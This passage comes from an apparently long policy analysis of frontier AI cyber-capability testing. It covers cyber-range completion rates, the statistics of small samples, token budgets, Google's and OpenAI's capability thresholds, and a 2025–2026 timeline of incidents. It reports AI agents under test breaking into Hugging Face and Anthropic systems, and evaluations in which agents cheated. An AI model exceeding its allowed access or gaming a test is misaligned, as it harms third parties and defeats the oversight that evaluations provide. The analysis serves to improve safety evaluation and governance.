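| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 | About 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 10 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April result | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 10 | Not stated | 6 |
| GPT-5.5, May result | 10 | Not stated | 3 |
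| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 10 | 17 | 1 |

The newest figures come from CAISI and UK AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. By then, four closed models had completed the range, and the two most capable had done so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The assessment doesn't name the models.

GPT-5.5 appears twice because its published results differ. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives 2 of 10, from results that UK AISI released on 30 April. Anterola and colleagues also give 2 of 10, citing OpenAI's documentation. AISI gave 3 of 10 in a post in May and didn't explain the change. It may have tested a variant, because a chart caption in The Decoder labels the model "GPT-5.5-Cyber", although AISI refers to it only as GPT-5.5. Chance alone could easily account for one extra completion.

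Results for different versions of Mythos Preview are also easy to mix up. Anterola and colleagues list 22 steps beside 6 completions, but the 22 steps come from the April version, which had 3 completions.

### What ten attempts can show

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing the range on each attempt, and testers run ten attempts. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and testers would then report that the model couldn't complete the range.

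One can also ask which true rates are compatible with a run of failures. If a model fails n times in a row, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its completion rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all ten of its attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26%. At that rate, it would have a 5% chance of failing every time. So a model that really finishes a quarter of its attempts could fail all ten, and the result wouldn't be very surprising.

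The table below uses the $85 that AISI estimated for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the true rate | Chance of missing a model with a true rate of 10% | Cost at $85 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% | $425 |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | $850 |
| 29 | 10% | 5% | $2,465 |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% | $5,015 |
| 299 | 1% | Almost none | $25,415 |

Anterola and colleagues put the completion rates of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex below 5%. That may be true, but showing it from failures alone would take 59 failed attempts per model, and Opus 4.6 had ten. In April, the other two had each made only five attempts of up to 100 million tokens, which leaves an upper bound of 45% on their completion rates. Rates near that bound are implausible, because a model that finished 45% of its attempts would average at least 14 steps even if it completed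 no steps in the others, and these two averaged about 11.

An attacker has no reason to stop at ten attempts, as a tester might. If a model's true success rate is 1%, a test of ten attempts would record no successes 90% of the time. A criminal who made 300 attempts on different companies, each as weakly defended as the range, would have a 95% chance of at least one success, for about $25,500 at the same price. Real companies vary and some would notice the attacks, so 95% is a rough upper limit. Even so, the attacker needs only one success, and the test is least reliable for models that rarely succeed.

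Running more attempts is a cheap way to reduce this error. At those prices, going from 10 to 59 adds about $4,200. Newer models may cost more to run, and testers have to check the results, but the expense is still small for a company deciding whether to release a frontier model.

Testing on so few networks introduces another error, which more attempts on the same range don't remove. The Last Ones is a single task, so if a model can't get past one step, its completion rate will be zero however often the testers repeat the run. The model might still be able to complete an intrusion into another company's network. The confidence bounds above cover only the variation between runs on this network.

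Small samples also make it hard to rank models. The later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version in 3 of 10. If the two were equally good, nine completions would split at least this unevenly 37% of the time. There is stronger evidence of improvement from UK AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", which the later version completed in 3 of 10 attempts after the earlier version had failed to complete it.

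### How the budget limits the score

A model that runs out of tokens halfway through the network gets the same completion score as a model that could never have finished. Anterola and colleagues report that Folkerts and colleagues found performance on the range rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens. Those gains must be in steps completed, because no model had finished the range at that time.

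Suppose a model averages 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, about the largest gain observed. If another tenfold increase added another six steps, the model would average 22 with a billion tokens. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three attempts in ten. So a model could appear well below the trigger at the standard budget of 100 million tokens but cross it with a billion. A billion tokens would cost about $850 at Opus prices and about $12 at the price AISI gives for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

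That is an extrapolation, and the curves do flatten eventually. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the average score at the full budget with the score at half the budget, and counts the curve as flat if the difference implies a gain of less than one percentage point for a tenfold increase in budget. Of the five models tested on The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview had flattened by 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get any further, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, still short of completion.

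The other three models, GPT-5.1-Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had not completed the range and were still improving when their budgets ran out. The budget was still limiting their scores, and these are the models for which a trigger that fires at the first completion would have mattered.

Tests of component skills can have the same problem. In the study's results on UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. In separate work with Irregular, UK AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when they had a larger budget. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points.

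Newer models usually gain more from large budgets because they can solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. A budget that was generous for the models of 2025 will therefore probably limit later models more, and a trigger tied to it will tend to fire later relative to what attackers can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that changing the cap changes how fast the frontier appears to move. Comparable results require a fixed budget, but evaluators can report scores across a range of budgets, as the inference study recommends, and include some well above the standard one.

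### Tools, restarts and missing steps

UK AISI doesn't claim to get the best possible performance from every model it tests. In its July comparison of open-weight models, it made no special effort to draw out their abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The inference study likewise used simple methods that would work on many tasks, so its results are a lower limit on what a determined team could get.

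Tests can also underestimate attackers because testers start each attempt from the beginning to keep the attempts comparable. An attacker who has got halfway can keep the stolen passwords and start the next attempt from there. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model build on progress that a different model had made, which saved time and money. If an attacker can join two half-finished runs, a completion rate based on fresh starts is too low, perhaps by a lot.

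A single hard step can also hide a model's ability to do the steps after it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI says this result can't show whether the model lacked the skill for that step or lost the ability to plan over a long task. In April, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show weakness against industrial systems. A criminal who could do that part by hand would have found out what the model could do next, which the test didn't measure.

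### Why a completed range can overstate the danger

The factors described so far make a model look less capable than it is, but the ranges themselves make it look more capable, because they are easier to attack than a well-run company. UK AISI's two original ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alert, such as scanning every machine or trying every password. After the first completions, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks to which it already had access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

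*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University, 2026) comes closer to defended conditions. It uses eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some have antivirus software, honeypots (decoy machines that reveal an intruder who touches them) or a monitoring operator that reacts to suspicious behaviour. The networks also include machines with no exploitable flaw, and an agent can't reach every machine directly. A separate set of tests covers 110 flaws in 15 real web applications.

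The best of the six systems, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks and 16.1% of the web tasks. The agents often missed hidden entry points and failed to complete long attacks, and their results varied between runs. They set off honeypots and left warning signs for defenders. But they altered their attack code to get past defences on individual machines and found flaws the researchers had not planted, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program.

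These percentages aren't completion rates, so they can't be compared with GPT-5.5's completion rate of 2 or 3 in 10 on The Last Ones. A system can solve a third of the tasks without taking over a whole network. Only some of the ranges have defences, and the ranges also differ from The Last Ones in layout, software and budgets. The results show that agents struggle in more realistic networks, but not how much defenders contribute to that.

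Liu and colleagues also tested how much hints help the agent. At first they gave it only the address of the machine where it could enter. When they also gave it a map of the network, specific known flaws and other hints, GPT-5.5's score inside the networks rose from 31.7% to 46.3%, and its score on the web tasks doubled to 33.0%. An experienced attacker might supply such information, so a test that withholds it measures autonomy correctly but underestimates what the model could do with that attacker.

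Both Astra models solved Zero Energy despite its stronger security controls, though no human defenders were watching. Sperisen and colleagues want tests that include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but they warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive. Adding defenders would also make the sampling problem worse. If a defended run costs fifty times as much, testers will make fewer runs, yet they would need more to see a success, because success against defenders should be rarer.

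Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks and that its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt that disaster is imminent once a model completes a cyber range. It is weaker evidence of what the model could do without safeguards, because the public versions run with the safeguards that testers turn off.

The two biases don't cancel out. A larger budget and more attempts would give a better estimate of how often a model can finish The Last Ones, but no number of attempts there would show how often it could succeed against a competent security team. For a trigger like Meta's Cyber 1, which counts only hardened targets, the range's lack of defenders is probably the larger problem. For attacks on small companies with unpatched systems and nobody watching, the range is a closer match, and the underestimate from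 limited budgets and attempts matters more.

### Safeguards at the first completion

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum trigger based on The Last Ones. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model's completion rate was "distinguishable from zero". The test would use a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, fixed testing software and a number of attempts chosen in advance. They treat the first completion as a real change in capability because no model from before 2026 had completed the range, and they think people would find a first completion harder to dispute than a chosen rate such as 5%.

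A statistical test is meant to keep the trigger from depending on one lucky run. The trigger fires when the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a success rate, is above zero.

This test doesn't do what they want. The lower end, L, is the rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring. After one completion in n attempts, it satisfies

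1 − (1 − L)ⁿ = 0.025, so L = 1 − 0.975^(1/n).

L is 0.25% for ten attempts and about 0.0025% for a thousand. It shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, because a model with a true rate of zero could not have finished even once. With no completions, the lower end is exactly zero. The rule therefore amounts to requiring at least one completion, however many attempts the developer makes.

One completion is still good evidence if it is genuine. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers would have to read the record of the successful run and check that the agent had carried out the attack. A fault in the range could also produce a false completion, and the confidence interval doesn't account for either cheating or faults.

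If the completion is genuine, chance can only make the rule fire too rarely. How strict the rule is depends on the number of attempts. A model with a true rate of 10% would trigger it 65% of the time in ten attempts, 95% in 29 and only 27% in three. Anterola and colleagues require developers to choose the number in advance, but their statement of the rule doesn't set one. A company could commit to three attempts, follow the rule exactly, and probably miss such a model. For the rule to work as a common floor, it needs a minimum number of attempts that applies to every developer. Alternatively, it could use the upper end of the interval and require safeguards until a developer had shown that the rate was below, say, 5%, so a developer that ran too few attempts would have to keep the safeguards.

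Setting the threshold at zero does have an advantage over setting it slightly higher. If the rule required the lower end of the interval to exceed 5%, GPT-5.5 would have stayed below the threshold in April, with two completions in ten (a lower end of 2.5%), and crossed it in May, with three (6.7%). With the threshold at zero, both results have the same consequence.

Whether one completion is early enough depends on the harm. The Last Ones is an easy range: a small network without defenders, where the model begins inside. A single completion therefore falls well short of a billion-dollar attack on a hardened target, so the rule gives some warning of that kind of harm. The first completion came in April 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months later, in September, and could also complete Zero Energy, a much harder range but still one without human defenders. Five months might be enough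 time for a company with safeguards nearly ready, but might not be for one that had to start from nothing.

For attacks on small, poorly defended companies, the trigger gives almost no warning, because the test resembles those attacks. A criminal who can do the step where the model stalls doesn't have to wait for a model that can complete the whole intrusion. The trigger could still block a release, because testing can happen before deployment, as it did for UK AISI's first results on Mythos Preview, but the safeguards would have to be ready by then.

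The step counts also show that a model that fires the trigger may differ little from one that doesn't. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps over ten attempts, one of which completed all 32, so the other nine must have averaged about 15. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. Apart from Kimi K3's one complete run, the two records are nearly the same, but the rule would require safeguards only for Kimi K3. If the developer of Opus 4.6 had made 50 attempts, or allowed a billion tokens for each, the model might well have finished once in February, two months before Mythos Preview did.

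Anterola and colleagues intend the rule to be the lowest of several levels, which also include finding unknown flaws without human help and attacking hardened targets from start to finish. Having several levels helps because models don't necessarily acquire these abilities in that order. Kimi K3 completed the range once even though it had failed all the Chrome exploit tests, so the end-to-end trigger fired first, and a trigger based on browser exploits would have missed it. They also report that AI agents have already found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which they consider enough to reach the discovery level for that kind of target.

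Nobody can yet enforce such a shared minimum. Anterola and colleagues say that outsiders could check part of it by running a standard range, but that no existing body could require the rest of the audit. California's law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for falling short of a shared minimum.

Kimi K3 shows what can happen without enforcement. It met the proposed condition in July. If its true completion rate is 10%, another set of ten attempts would have had a 35% chance of producing no completions, and the assessors would have reported that it couldn't complete the range. Moonshot AI later released the model's weights, as TechInformed reports, so anyone with a copy can now make as many attempts as they can pay for.

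## Early-warning levels, safety margins and precautionary decisions

A developer whose tests may miss a dangerous model can compensate by acting before any test shows that a model is dangerous. Google sets an early-warning level below its critical level. OpenAI has kept its levels unchanged but has accepted weaker evidence that a model has reached them. The European Union's Code of Practice requires its signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

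### How Google sets its alerts

Google's first framework already included an early warning. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) promised tests that would give notice before a model reached a critical level, and a plan for applying protections to any model that triggered the warning.

Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alert threshold at the point where a model might reach a critical level before Google's next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version's added abilities are great enough to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable.

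The framework doesn't fix a testing interval or a width for the buffer, but the definition implies a minimum. Suppose that Google made a full assessment every three months, and that the length of task models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated. A model just below the alert threshold must still be below the critical level three months later. The threshold can therefore be no higher than

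2^(−3/4.7) = 0.64, or 64% of the critical length.

At a doubling time of eight months, the limit would be 77%.

An alert set at 64% of the critical length can still come very late. A model at 63% in January would not trigger it, and its successor could be at 98% by April. Google would then get its first alert about four days before a model reached the critical level. The alert would have to be at 23% to leave the 10 months that the company in the earlier illustration needed. Google describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than its critical levels, which sounds closer to 64%. Such an alert is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but it doesn't reliably leave time to build anything.

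Google has also loosened the link between the alert and test scores. In the February 2025 version, Google attached a specific alert threshold to a set of evaluations. The threshold may now also draw on expert assessments and other information. This could make the alert more sensitive, because experts may notice a danger that the tests miss. But an outsider can't tell from a model's scores alone whether the alert should have fired.

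### Two reasons to move an alert

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and what risk it poses, with help from outside experts "as needed". Google then draws up a response plan, which usually centres on the protections it would want at the critical level, such as better security for the weights, refusal training and monitoring for misuse.

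Google may also move the threshold for two reasons. If faster progress has made the buffer too small, Google can adjust the threshold or test more often. In the illustration, the adjustment would lower the alert from 77% to 64%. If a model has set off the alert but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the response plan may include updating the threshold. This presumably means raising it, because an alert that every new model sets off can't warn of the next one.

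Raising an alert threshold is sometimes right. Many capture-the-flag tests turned out to be poor indicators of danger once models began to pass them. If a test is easier than its designers thought, a model that passes it is further from the critical level than they believed, and a higher threshold restores the buffer they intended.

The same power could also let a company gradually shrink the buffer. Suppose an alert starts two doublings below the critical level, and the company raises it by half the remaining distance after each alarm. After three alarms, the alert is a quarter of a doubling below the critical level, and the notice it gives has fallen from 9.4 months to about five weeks. Each move could seem reasonable at the time, because the model that had just set off the alarm was below the critical level. A company could avoid this by keeping the old alert and its response plan and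 adding a second alert closer to the critical level, though Google's framework doesn't require it to.

### Alerts from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

In 2025, Google tested Gemini 2.5 against two critical levels for cyber, one for autonomy and one for uplift. The model reached neither level but crossed the alert threshold for uplift, according to *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Google tested autonomy mainly with capture-the-flag challenges ranging from undergraduate to professional difficulty, and uplift with eight challenges covering reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security.

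Both sets of tests therefore measured component skills. This is hard to avoid because a test meant to give warning before end-to-end autonomy has to measure something less than a complete intrusion. Adding a safety margin before an end-to-end trigger brings back the false alarms that supporters of such triggers wanted to avoid.

Google tries to limit these by connecting the skills to real attacks. For its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind followed Rodriguez and colleagues in considering how far foreseeable AI progress could reduce the cost of each step in past attacks.

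Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* on ConductAtlas, a site that archives technology companies' terms and policies, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the critical level and that Google kept its mitigations active.

Taken literally, the alert on Gemini 2.5 was a warning that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. That didn't happen, so the alert was premature as a forecast, though better timed as a signal to start preparing. It came at least 10 months before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026, the first of these models for which it published a more worrying result.

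It is harder to tell what Google did with the time. Google didn't visibly restrict who could use the models in response to the alerts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists the consumer app, the developer interface and the company's cloud services among that model's distribution channels. Google may have prepared privately, since Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that it applies protections before models reach critical levels as part of ordinary development. The repeated alerts also don't show whether Google moved the threshold, because they are consistent with both a fixed threshold and one that rose more slowly than the models improved.

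Google did take precautions with Argon. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that the company gave the model first to trusted cyber defenders, who would also get a version without cyber guardrails. Ordinary customers had to wait while Google adjusted the guardrails using feedback from early testers. Google said it could not safely release capabilities at this level without a phased approach. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Google released a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, later that month, again giving trusted defenders access before ordinary customers.

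In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's finding on Argon, that the company "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" its critical level for cyber uplift. The wording is odd because an alert already means that a model may be approaching that level, and Google's models had been setting off alerts since 2025. Read strictly, the statement is weaker than an alert, although thezvi takes it to mean that Argon may have crossed the threshold.

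Under the framework, a model that hasn't reached the cyber level counts as an acceptable risk, with no further conditions. A model that has reached it needs a safety case before general release, and Google recommends stronger security for its weights, including protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. Describing Argon as "approaching" the level leaves it unclear which of these standards its protections are meant to meet.

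### Who can check Google's buffer

Outsiders have more safety information to work with than they used to. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally contains a model's safety results, apparently breaking promises made at the Seoul summit. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long and has sections on outside testing of the model's cyber abilities and on how well its cyber safeguards resist attack. However, thezvi complains that he couldn't work out what many of the scores mean.

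The decisions remain internal. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post on the blog frontierrisk by a member of the research organisation GovAI, notes that the framework doesn't specify when outside experts take part, what information they receive or who can block a release. An outside expert could object to a higher alert threshold only after learning that Google had raised it.

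Google's disclosure policy has a similar gap. Google aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The policy states no such aim for early-warning alerts, even though defenders would gain most from hearing about a dangerous capability before it arrives.

Google can also accept more risk without changing any threshold. When it decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it may consider what other public models can do. If another company's model is equally capable and poorly protected, Google reasons that releasing its own adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models are only 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, so a company could use it within months of almost any launch. If every company did so, the least careful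 one would determine the safety margin for all of them.

### The lower levels that leave out cyber

In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels come with their own requirements, unlike alerts, which indicate that a model may be getting close to a critical level. Once a model reaches a tracked level for a misuse risk, Google must develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and get internal approval before general release, but it doesn't need a safety case.

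Google has a tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another for models with enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. It has none for cyber, though it may add levels for other risks as its understanding of the threats develops.

This leaves a gap in the cyber scale between the alert and the critical level. A model in that gap gets a response plan, which may be no more than a new threshold. If cyber had a tracked level, such a model might need safeguards.

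The omission matters because much of the expected harm from AI-assisted hacking comes from medium-sized attacks. The criminal who used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations did real damage, but far less than companies' critical levels are designed for. Companies could use a tracked level to cover AI help with attacks like that and reserve the critical level for disasters.

A tracked level for cyber would be difficult to write. The blog frontierrisk points out that Google's tracked and critical levels for biological and similar weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the framework doesn't distinguish. In cyber, where many small thefts can do more total damage than one large attack, Google would also have to decide whether to count damage per incident or per year. If it counted per year, ordinary phishing might reach the level.

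### Acting without proof

OpenAI has gained some safety margin by applying a level's safeguards before it could show that a model had reached that level. By December 2025, it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. In February 2026, it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cyber. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

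In a December post, OpenAI had already set out the safeguards such a model would need. They included training models to refuse clear requests for abuse, and monitoring that could block an answer or send the request to a less capable model. OpenAI also hired specialist teams to attack the whole system as a determined adversary would. The post described High more loosely than the framework does, including models that could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model could provide that help well before it could automate the intrusions.

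Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a precedent in biology. The company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that its third safety level, ASL-3, guards against, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

The more uncertain the tests are, the more time this approach gains. Suppose testers can measure a model's task length only to within a factor of two in either direction. A company that waits for proof acts when the lowest plausible value reaches the trigger, and its best estimate is then twice the trigger. A company that acts once it can't rule the level out acts when the highest plausible value reaches the trigger, and its best estimate is then half the trigger. The second company therefore acts two doublings earlier, which is 9.4 months if task length doubles every 4.7 months.

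| Measurement is accurate to within a factor of | Time gained over acting on the best estimate | Time gained over waiting for proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 1.5 | 2.7 months | 5.5 months |
| 2 | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |
| 4 | 9.4 months | 18.8 months |

The margin is therefore largest when the tests are poor, which is when a company most needs one. A company with a very accurate test would get almost no advance notice from a lower standard of proof, so it would need a separate alarm at a lower level. The calculation also assumes that errors go equally in both directions. If the testers' tools and budgets make a model look half as capable as it is, that bias uses up the whole 4.7 months in the third row.

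### The "cannot rule out" decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. It based this on expert assessments and on internal evaluations from the previous few days, which showed large advances in coding and hacking. It had reached the conclusion only the night before, and it gave no scores.

Besides pausing some internal work and monitoring the rest, the company began moving tests into isolated environments and restricting the model's access to networks and tools. It also increased its efforts to break its own safeguards, and said it would recommend security controls to the outside organisations that would test Astra. That was sensible, because a test had recently led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

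OpenAI declared Astra Critical 25 days later. That would have been far too little time to develop a new kind of safeguard, but a company can disconnect a test environment or pause a training run within a day. Acting without proof works well for protections like these, which the company already knows how to apply. Protections that take longer to put in place need a signal that comes while the model is still clearly below the level. OpenAI had used such a signal for biology in June 2025, when it described the safeguards, tests and security controls it was preparing as its models approached High.

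"Cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, so the standard is easy to weaken. Strictly, a company that sees even a 2% chance that a model is Critical can't rule it out, but it might see a 20% chance and still call the evidence too weak to act on. Stating the probability at which each measure applies would be clearer. With the invented costs used earlier, monitoring was worthwhile above 3% and restricting the model to vetted customers was worthwhile above 20%. A company could publish such figures in advance without revealing anything useful to attackers.

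If a company treats every new model as High as a precaution, the label no longer distinguishes one model from another. This does no harm if the safeguards are not too burdensome to leave on permanently. But someone then has to notice when a model goes well beyond High, and the only warning left is evidence that a model is approaching Critical.

Outsiders can see when a company takes a precaution, and they have some reason to believe it, because a pause costs money and delays a product. They can't see the models for which the company decided it *could* rule out the danger. OpenAI said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra, but the testers would be examining a model OpenAI had already flagged. Giving them some of the models the company had cleared would be a better check on its standard of proof.

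### A margin required by rule

The European Code of Practice requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate to the risk. It must allow for changes after the assessment, such as new abilities, for errors in the assessment, such as a failure to draw out the model's full performance, and for safeguards that work less well than expected.

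Google's framework contains some of the same considerations. When Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, it may consider improvements in capability since the assessment and the chance that somebody will circumvent or disable the protections. The blog frontierrisk finds that the 2026 version's clearer layout of the risk management process makes it easier to understand how Google meets some of its legal duties. It also welcomes that Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't appear to have written a separate document for regulators.

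The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, and reasonable methods give very different answers. Suppose testers may have underestimated a model's task length by up to a factor of two, better tools may double it after release, and three months will pass before the next assessment. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, three months of progress multiplies it by about 1.56.

| How the company sets its margin | Where it would have to act, relative to the tier | Equivalent time |
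|---|---|---|
| It allows only for the largest single factor | 50% | 4.7 months |
| It treats the two uncertain factors as independent errors, then adds three months of progress | 24% | 9.6 months |
| It assumes that all three happen in full | 16% | 12.4 months |

The middle method assumes that the two uncertain factors are unlikely to both be at their worst. It measures each in doublings and combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This is probably the most defensible of the three methods if the factors are independent, but a company could still call its margin appropriate if it used the first or third. The rule therefore does more to make companies think about a margin than to guarantee any particular amount of time.

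The Code improves on a purely voluntary buffer mainly because someone outside the company can question the company's choice. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which can press a company to explain why it chose 50% rather than 24%. The public may see only a summary. However, signing is voluntary, and officials without access to the model must rely heavily on the company's own tests.

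Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached. They must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions, and they can give it as a range of dates or as probabilities. Google says in its public framework that it may change its alert thresholds if the rate of progress makes the buffer inadequate, but the framework gives no date for reaching the cyber level.

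A forecast is useful because it gives a company a date to plan around, so the company can start lengthy work before any model triggers a warning. The AI Office can also compare the forecasts with what happens. UK AISI's experience in 2026 suggests that forecasts may often predict capabilities later than they arrive, and a company whose forecasts repeatedly made this error would have good reason to widen its safety margin.

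A forecast as vague as "between six months and five years" is hard to get wrong but not much help in deciding when to start preparing safeguards. The early end of the range matters most, because the safeguards have to be ready if progress is fast. If a company sees a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within eight months, and its safeguards take ten months to prepare, it has already accepted a 10% chance of being late. This is true even if its median forecast is two years away.

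## When triggers fired and when harm occurred, 2025 to 2026

By December 2026, there had been enough formal ratings and real intrusions to compare their dates. Dates alone can't show that a trigger fired too late. An intrusion is evidence of that only if the safeguards tied to the trigger would have prevented it.

The table lists each intrusion under the month it happened or was detected. Where that month is unclear, the table uses the month of disclosure.

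| Date | Skill results | Complete range runs | Formal ratings | Real intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Sept 2025 | GPT-5 scores 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests | None | None at High | Espionage campaign using Anthropic's coding agent |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76% on the same tests | None | OpenAI plans as though each new model could reach High | |
| Feb 2026 | | None | GPT-5.3-Codex is the first model OpenAI treats as High | |
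| April 2026 | Mythos Preview succeeds on 73% of UK AISI's expert tasks | Mythos Preview finishes "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 | None for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic restricts its release | |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 fails all 41 browser exploit tasks | Kimi K3 finishes "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: High | OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face; Anthropic discloses three intrusions during tests |
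| Aug 2026 | | | OpenAI can't rule out Critical for Astra | Meta discloses an intrusion by its AI |
| Sept 2026 | Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench | | Astra: Critical | |
| Oct 2026 | | | | Attack on the European Commission; $6.3 billion theft from Binance; a startup's agents enter Anthropic's business systems |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra exploits recent Chrome and V8 flaws in 53.5% of attempts | | GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol: Critical | Attacks on the Canadian government and Britain's welfare department |
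| Dec 2026 | | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy | | |

At OpenAI, the High level came before complete attacks, as an early trigger should. The company first applied it in February, and UK AISI published the first completed range run by an OpenAI model on 30 April. That lead time of under three months would have been far too short for a company that needed 10 months to prepare and started only in February.

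The Critical trigger gave no lead time by this measure. Astra reached Critical in September because of its exploits, and in December UK AISI reported that the same model had solved Zero Energy. Astra could presumably already take over a network like Zero Energy when it set off the trigger. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes the institute as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

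### Intrusions during testing

The Hugging Face break-in is the most useful case because OpenAI has published both the duties that applied and its view of what would have prevented the break-in. According to OpenAI's August summary, it happened during cyber evaluations of several models running with reduced safeguards. The main model was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) described this research model as a prototype it had never intended to release.

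OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, treats Sol as High. OpenAI can't have rated the prototype Critical at the time, because it later described Astra as the first model with that rating. At High, the company only had to apply security controls during development, whereas a Critical rating would have required it to reduce the risk of severe harm during development too.

OpenAI says, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards it already used in its products would have prevented the incident. It gives no figures, and it has an interest in the claim because it reflects well on those products. If the claim is right, the trigger for safeguards in development came too late, because the protections existed in July and a Critical rating would probably have extended them, or something stronger, to the evaluation.

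That doesn't settle the dispute over end-to-end autonomy. Component skills could already trigger OpenAI's High threshold, which the company had been applying since February. A trigger more sensitive to those skills would have changed nothing, because the safeguards attached to High didn't fully cover testing. Attaching development safeguards to High would have helped, and OpenAI did roughly that in August.

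Woodward and Rogoyski blame a failure of containment rather than any threshold. They argue that the models followed their instructions and that the operators hadn't reliably enforced any boundaries. They add that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems without owning a frontier model. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that industry critics also blame many of the year's incidents on the companies' security lapses.

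This reading is compatible with the first, since a trigger is one way to make containment compulsory. But it leads to different advice, which is to isolate any agent instructed to attack something, whatever its rating. That seems right for tests of hacking ability, though a trigger may still be useful for ordinary training runs.

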